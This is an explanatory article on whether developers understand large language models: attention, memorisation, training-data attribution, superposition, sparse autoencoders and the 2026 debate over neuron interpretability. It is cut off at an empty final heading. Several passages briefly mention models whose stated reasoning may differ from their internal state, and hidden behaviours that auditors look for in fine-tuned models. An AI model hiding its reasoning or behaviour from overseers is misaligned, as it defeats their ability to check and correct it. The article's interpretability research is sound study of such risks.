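# Do the developers of large language models know what their systems attend to and which sources shape their predictions?

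## What a language model attends to and what it learns from

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces its answers by repeating this prediction, adding one word at a time. The companies that build these models wrote the code, chose the training text and can inspect every number inside the finished program. But people disagree about whether the companies know which words in a conversation a model uses when it answers, and which training documents influenced that answer.

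### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text available to the model when it predicts the next token: the user's question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, any web pages a search tool has fetched, and any part of the answer already written. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned". The next word could be "right", "around" or "back", so the model gives each a probability and the software picks one partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers.

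The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and let training adjust them. The training program feeds in a snippet of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Training repeats this trillions of times.

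This first and longest stage is pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient guide to the rest. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Another 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents, so that the models could handle longer contexts. (OpenAI gives no such breakdown, but OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts its datasets at trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and video.)

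After pretraining, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers next fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of example conversations. Many then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so much of the text that shapes the model at this stage is its own. The order of these stages varies. Among the open models that *Represented but misread* (2026) compares, OLMo 2 went through reinforcement learning last, Apertus 1.5 went through it before preference tuning, and one version of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning. The facts in an answer may come mostly from pretraining, and its style from later stages.

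### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Attention itself is a little older. According to *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), earlier translation systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, which made translations of long sentences worse. Attention instead let the system take a weighted average over the source words, with new weights for each word of the translation. Vaswani and colleagues removed the older sequential components and used attention as the only way to pass information between positions in the text.

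A transformer first converts each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, calls this running list the residual stream. It held 512 numbers per token in the original transformer and can run to tens of thousands in large models. Each layer contains neurons and attention heads. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one position and responds more or less strongly to it. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to a later one. After the last layer, a matrix turns the list at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

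*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and 28,672 neurons. That makes 5,120 heads and about 2.3 million neurons.

### One attention head, worked by hand

At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned parameters, producing three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into shares, and uses the shares to average the values. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the operation as

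Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of each query with each key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dot products tend to get bigger as the queries and keys get longer, which slows training. Dividing by √dₖ counteracts that. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1.

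Suppose a model is predicting what follows "Keep that thought in". In this example, with invented numbers, one attention head has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) at "in", and its keys at "Keep", "that" and "thought" are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Each key has four entries, so the head divides the dot product of the query with each key by √4 = 2.

| Earlier token | Query · key | Score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
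|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| that | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| thought | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the values at the three tokens are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weighted average is about (0.76, 0.33). Another matrix maps this back to the full length of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "in". A real head would also give some weight to "in" itself, which the example leaves out, but none to later tokens, because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

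The weights are shares, so they depend on one another. If the score on "Keep" increases from 2 to 3, its weight rises to 0.84, and the weight on "that" falls from 0.24 to 0.11 even though its own score is unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's matrices form two circuits with separable functions. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value matrix and the output matrix, which maps the result back to the residual stream's size, form the OV circuit. This circuit determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the prediction. In their notation, which leaves out the √dₖ, the attention weights are A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_K x), where x is the residual stream, and the information that moves is W_O W_V x.

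The separation can produce odd mistakes. In one of their examples from very small models, a head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at" and raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit has the same effect from either word, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". A reader who saw only the attention weight on "keep" would know where the head attended but not what it copied. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit, and researchers have since argued about whether the weights explain anything.

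Not every layer in a current model attends to the whole context. In Olmo 3, three out of four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen3.5, only one layer in four uses full attention. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which carries earlier text forward in a running summary of fixed size and has no softmax weights to read.

### Text in the context and text from training

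A language model's answer depends on both its context and its training text. The model processes the context through attention while computing the answer, so anyone can test whether a sentence in the context mattered by deleting it and running the model again. The training text is no longer present at that point, and it affects the answer only through the parameters it changed during training.

OpenAI accordingly says that its models do not keep copies of their training data. Arithmetic supports this for most of the text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers enlarged the data until the memorised total stopped growing, and found a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter.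 *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from this and earlier work. Morris and colleagues cite a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. This extrapolates from experiments on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the full text to fit.

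Models can memorise some books far more than the average suggests. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, giving each model 50 tokens of a passage and measuring the probability that it would reproduce the next 50 exactly. Little of most books could be extracted, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books, including a few in full. The claim that models retain no copies is therefore too strong, at least for Meta's models.

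A model generates even a memorised passage token by token, with the same calculation that produces any other sentence, rather than retrieving it from a file. Nothing in that calculation labels the passage with the title of the book it came from. Ordinary knowledge is even harder to link to a particular document. A model gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack" because a vast number of training examples each adjusted the parameters slightly in that direction. Later examples on other subjects adjusted many of the same parameters again, so no parameter belongs to a single document. A chatbot with web search does look documents up, but it uses a separate search tool to fetch the page, which then becomes part of the model's context.

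*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two things that researchers had both been calling attribution. Corroborative attribution finds text that supports or matches a model's output, while contributive attribution finds training data that helped to cause the output. In the paper's running example, someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon and it answers "3,475 kilometers." An astronomy page that gives this figure corroborates the answer from any model, whether or not the model trained on that page.

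A document contributes to an answer if training the model again without that document would change the result. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two versions of this counterfactual test. One measures the change in loss on the original answer, and the other checks whether the meaning of the output changes. Suppose the original answer gave the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. Under the second version, if the retrained model output "At least 3,000 kilometers", the missing document would count as a contributor because the exact figure is gone. If it output "3,475,000 meters", the document would not count, because that is the same length in other units. The test can give awkward results for common facts. When thousands of pages state the moon's diameter, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so no single page counts as a contributor.

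The two kinds of attribution can easily point to different sources. A model may cite a page that fully supports its answer but had no effect on it, or be influenced by a document that doesn't support the answer. Worledge and colleagues note that the same counterfactual works for text in the context. Testing it there takes one extra run of the model without that text, while testing it for training text requires a new training run. For training text, researchers therefore mostly rely on estimates such as influence functions, which are formulas for how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less.

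### Four senses of "understand"

Claims that developers do or do not understand their models also turn on a word with several meanings. Four of them matter here:

- Knowing the design: being able to state the architecture and the training procedure.
- Observing the numbers: being able to read every parameter and every intermediate result.
- Explaining an output: being able to say which inputs and internal steps caused it, in terms a person can follow.
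- Predicting behaviour: being able to say in advance what the model will do with new inputs.

Developers know the design of their own models and can observe the numbers inside them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argued that this knowledge leaves a good deal unexplained. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and its builders understand those lines. After training, they also have a complete record of its weights and operations. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody they knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Their paper discusses image recognition and the game of Go and predates ChatGPT, but the distinction between knowing a network's code and weights and knowing how it produces its answers also applies to language models.

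One difficulty is the number of attention weights. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 5,120 heads of Llama 3.1 70B compute about 2.6 billion of them. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with the simplest case they could construct, a transformer with one layer of attention and no neurons. They could rewrite it exactly as tables showing which tokens attend to which and how that affects the prediction of the next token. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table for one head has 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding of the model to the way one understands a large database, because they understood the algorithm fully but the tables held too much for anyone to keep in mind.

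Reading the numbers a model computes is not enough to explain its output, because a number can appear during a calculation without affecting the result. Researchers therefore alter the activity of one component, or replace it with that component's activity from a run on a different prompt, and check whether the output changes. They have not agreed on what a complete explanation should look like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field with many intriguing results but little consensus on an overall framework.

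Predicting a model's behaviour is different from explaining it. A developer can be confident that a chatbot will answer a French question in French without being able to trace how it does so. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, so researchers may work out how a model handled one prompt and still be wrong about the next.

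## The view that developers do not understand their models

Many of the people who build large language models say that they do not understand them. In the best-known statement of this view, *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders tend to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is probably an overstatement, since Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. But many specialists agree that developers do not understand their models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The paper's 29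 authors, who include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce a network's behaviour.

People who hold this view argue that developers cannot explain a model's outputs or predict its behaviour from knowledge of what causes it. They accept that developers know the design of their models and can observe the numbers inside them. Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. A prediction based only on the model's past behaviour does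 not meet this standard.

In a footnote, Amodei also compares models to economies, snowflakes and human brains, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

### Capabilities that nobody wrote

The argument starts from the difference between a language model and ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping, but a model can summarise a financial document without anyone having written code for that. Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where a plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers similarly choose the architecture, the training algorithm and the broad type of data, but not how any one document affects the parameters.

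Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, used the same comparison, telling Quanta Magazine that someone who has watered and weeded a tomato plant still has no idea how it works.

The analogy doesn't prove much by itself, because botanists can dissect a tomato plant. The argument also needs evidence that training produces mechanisms a designer would not have expected, and Sharkey and colleagues give several examples. One small transformer learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, where a person might simply add and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. People eventually discovered what the networks were doing in both cases, so a mechanism that nobody designed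 can still be understood, but having written the training code gave no advantage in discovering it.

### Why access to every number is not enough

Quanta Magazine compares the data available to researchers to a perfect map of a person's brain plus an electrode on every neuron. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can also silence or stimulate any neuron in the network and test the network on any input, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain.

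The results of such experiments can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reports that even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, they may be able to change its knowledge of that concept by editing another. Some models contain many separate clusters of components that do exactly the same thing. In others, when researchers switched off one part, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. So if disabling a component leaves the answer unchanged, the component may have been irrelevant, or other components may have performed its function.

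Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering, whether of an engine or a neural network, as a cycle in which researchers divide the object into parts, propose what each part does, and test those proposals. In a language model, the obvious parts are the neurons, attention heads and layers, but many of these have no single function that anyone can identify.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

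In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) studied a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. An older image model had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, which means "having several meanings". A researcher who sees a polysemantic neuron fire learns little without also knowing which of its meanings applies.

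According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers found a few language-model neurons that they could interpret immediately, but the vast majority were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic too. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two more observations that turned researchers away from neurons: a model seems to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons at once. However, the paper's own experiments weaken the case against neurons.

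### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. Researchers call the pattern a direction and the concept a feature. Since there are more directions than neurons, the directions must overlap.

An invented example with four neurons and six concepts shows how this can work. Each concept activates two neurons:

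| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HTTP requests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hebrew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron in the table is polysemantic. Neuron 1 fires for citations, dialogue and HTTP requests, which have nothing in common, so a researcher who studied it alone would struggle to interpret it. Yet the network loses no information as long as only one concept is present. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 both fire, the text contains citations.

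The scheme fails when concepts occur together. Citations and Hebrew together activate all four neurons, as do dialogue and DNA sequences, and HTTP requests and Korean, so later layers could not tell these three combinations apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse concepts, which are absent from most text. Most concepts are sparse, and representing them this way can require far fewer neurons. For example, 512 neurons form 130,816 possible pairs.

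*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. It arose during ordinary training when the useful features were sparse, and the networks could also compute with features in superposition. The experiments show that superposition can happen, but not how much of it a large language model contains. The researcher Nick Cammarata now argues that it was the wrong explanation for the early examples.

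Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, going as far as allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons still mixed unrelated concepts. They explained the result with a simple example. Suppose four kinds of context are equally common, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and splits its probability among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two kinds.

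### Untangling one model with another

If a network uses superposition, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study the concepts. This is easy in the example above, because the table lists the directions. Adding the activity of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with zero gives 1 when the text contains citations and 0 when it contains any one of the other five concepts. Nobody has such a table for a real model. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis do not help much, because they can find at most as many directions as there are neurons, which in the example is four directions for six concepts.

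Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network on the activity of the first. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the neurons' activity x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. An encoder computes all the feature strengths at once as

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

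where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, bₑ is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the same calculation as the citation detector, except that training has to find the weights. A decoder then multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results to rebuild x.

The autoencoder's training loss is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt neuron activity, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. The penalty pushes most feature strengths to zero. Many different combinations of features could produce the same activity, and the penalty makes the problem solvable by favoring combinations that use few features.

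Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion records of activity from their 512-neuron model. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. No single neuron responded this way, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the feature affected the output. The researchers also found a nearly identical feature in a second model trained from different random starting values, which suggests that the feature was not just an artifact of the autoencoder.

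Anthropic later used the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found more than 30 million features. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Sparse autoencoders have since turned out to miss much of what large models compute.

### How few neurons researchers could explain in 2023

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested the claim that neurons are unreadable by having one of the paper's authors score 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The annotator looked at examples of both weak and strong activity, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when judged only by the text that activates them most. The median feature scored 12 out of a possible 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about what it represented. The gap is large, but it comes from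 one person's judgement of a tiny model.

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the explanation of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five short excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so a perfect prediction would score 1.

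*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports that the average score was 0.15 and that scores fell in deeper layers. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.33% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) says the same project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

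Both percentages describe what GPT-4 could explain in 2023. A neuron might score low because it is polysemantic or because it stands for a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 might also have explained it badly, since human explanations scored somewhat better. Even a high score covers only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

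### What the laboratories said in 2026

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to work out what its models were doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would in traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." Google DeepMind described its interpretability tools as a microscope and said it was looking for discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. A developer that could already explain its model's outputs would have little need to look for such discrepancies.

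Axios also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that AI was getting extremely capable and "no one fully understands the consequences of this". This is weaker evidence for the view than it appears, because Altman was writing about AI's effects on the world, and a person could understand every mechanism in a model without knowing what society will do with it.

Amodei's statement also deserves some caution, even though it reads like an admission against interest. In the same essay, he says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and he uses the need for more time to argue for export controls on chips. The essay is also more hopeful than its most quoted line. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers will be able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced models, and he said that Anthropic aimed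 to detect most model problems by 2027. He worries that models will improve faster than interpretability tools. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking models for bad behaviour was "starting to get really hard", and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

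## The view that models are already readable

Some people think it is an exaggeration to call language models black boxes. Their modest argument is that developers know a model's exact design and can read every number in it. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI startup Goodfire, goes much further and argues that most individual neurons in current language models already make sense to anyone who examines them with good tools.

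### Knowledge of the design

James Henry, who describes himself as an armchair AI researcher, gave a talk at his university's AI Day in November 2026 arguing that AI is not a black box. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) argues that a language model is opaque only to people who send it text and get text back through a company's interface, and that anyone who has the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Similarly, the blog post *do we understand how neural networks* describes the code and the training objective as things "we absolutely, positively are guaranteed to understand". Developers had to write both before they could train a model.

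Developers do know the design and can observe the numbers, but this helps them less with predicting behaviour. The design does rule some things out. For example, a layer that attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens cannot fetch anything directly from further back. Developers can also predict roughly how much a model's average loss will fall if they make it larger and train it on more text. Neither kind of knowledge is enough to predict what the model will answer to a particular question, or to explain why.

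At the same event, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how models like GPT and Claude work, and Henry agreed that the answer was no one. He compares language models to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does, yet Henry points out that nobody calls the worm a black box. But the worm also shows how little a complete diagram explains, even for a network thousands of times smaller than a language model.

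*If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), by the venture capital firm SignalFire, lists Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, and the linguist Emily Bender among critics of language models who think people fundamentally do understand them. But the remarks it cites are about what models are capable of. LeCun said that models regurgitate approximately what they were trained on, and Bender and her co-authors called them "stochastic parrots" that stitch together linguistic forms. Even if these claims are right, they don't identify which training text a model is regurgitating in a given answer.

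### Two famous examples, reinterpreted

Cammarata published the strong version in October 2026 in an informal essay of nearly 26,000 words, and he calls it a working hypothesis. He uses "clean" to mean that a neuron's jobs, even if it has several, belong together for reasons a person can find. If neurons are clean in this sense, researchers can study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

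The essay is partly a retraction. Cammarata and Chris Olah were co-authors of *Zoom In* (2020), which helped persuade researchers that neural networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. The paper's evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. One of the model's neurons, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers had studied such neurons with feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, InceptionV1's training photographs included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata made the algorithm match how real images activate the neuron, and looked at what suppressed the neuron most. He concluded that the neuron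 detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. This explains the neuron better than "cats and cars", because it covers images that nobody would have predicted from the old description.

The other example was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team traced the circuit, switched parts of it off, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera with its two sides symmetrical. Cars seen from the front also fit that description. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

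Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. He then retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged them all broadly legible. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

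Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut a layer of 480 curve-detecting neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons had a recognisable but broader role. A single "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This result counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of room, but it seems less decisive than it sounds. The superposition hypothesis predicts overlap mainly for concepts that are rarely present, and curves appear in almost every photograph.

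### Recursive generalization

Many neurons appear to do several unrelated things, which Cammarata explains by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, he says, a neuron grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own, like the branches of a tree. In a language model, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step followed from the one before, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated jobs.

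Under recursive generalization, knowing one of a neuron's functions gives a researcher a clue to the next, whereas under superposition it reveals almost nothing about the others. This is because a network in superposition could have combined its concepts in many almost equally good ways.

The danger is that an inventive enough person can connect almost any two things. Leiphone gives an example from the essay in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. That chain would convince few people as an explanation after the fact, but it can be tested by checking whether the intermediate steps appear during training in the right order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

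### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, attracted the most attention. A neuron in such a model can have positive or negative activity, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

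Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one thing, on the layer, and above all on how much weak activity the count includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The labelling tool also made mistakes. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool could not detect this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata removed the overall score from a draft but restored it because early readers wanted a rough number.

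The difference between Cammarata's 90% and the 1.7% of neurons that his OpenAI project could interpret in 2023 is therefore not entirely due to progress. The models and tools have improved, but the standard has changed too. Bricken and colleagues, for example, counted weak activity when they scored neurons in 2023. Cammarata thinks researchers should largely trust a neuron's own range of activity and give less attention to its weakest responses. This approach is defensible if the weak responses have little effect on the output, which an experiment can check.

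### What the companion paper found

Experiments are needed because people can find convincing explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scanner and careless statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.) A good label for a neuron should let someone predict what the neuron will do.

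The technical paper that Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. On each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activity. The loss rose by 2.9%, so weak activity does seem to matter little, at least on average.

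They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a description as broad as "US states" would probably be good enough for a neuron that fires only for Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted, token by token, the strong activity that the description predicted. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

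Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay's title suggests. They write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and claim only that a neuron's important activity serves a few functions that a short description can capture.

Work from outside Goodfire supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that most of the neurons involved in recalling a fact represent concepts related to it.

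### How other researchers responded

Sam Altman praised the essay, and a researcher at OpenAI called it a "major moment in scientific history", according to Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026). But OpenAI was an interested party. It had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

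Specialists whom MIT Technology Review consulted were more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far.

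Potts responded to the essay three weeks before the companion paper came out. "Hunch" is now too harsh a word for the claim that many neurons have short, useful descriptions, though the most detailed evidence comes from one model.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons whose function a person can name. Understanding a model also requires knowing how its neurons affect one another, and the 2.3 million neurons in Llama 3.1 70B form about 2.6 trillion pairs. Someone could label nearly every neuron and still know only a tiny fraction of the interactions between them.

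Nanda's assessment fits the practical results best. Neurons are a useful tool that needs no extra training, but not a revolutionary one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

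In the post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) recalled that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on the strange prompts that people worry about. The critic also noted that nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether the method works on commercial models with secret architectures.

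### From a labelled neuron to an explained answer

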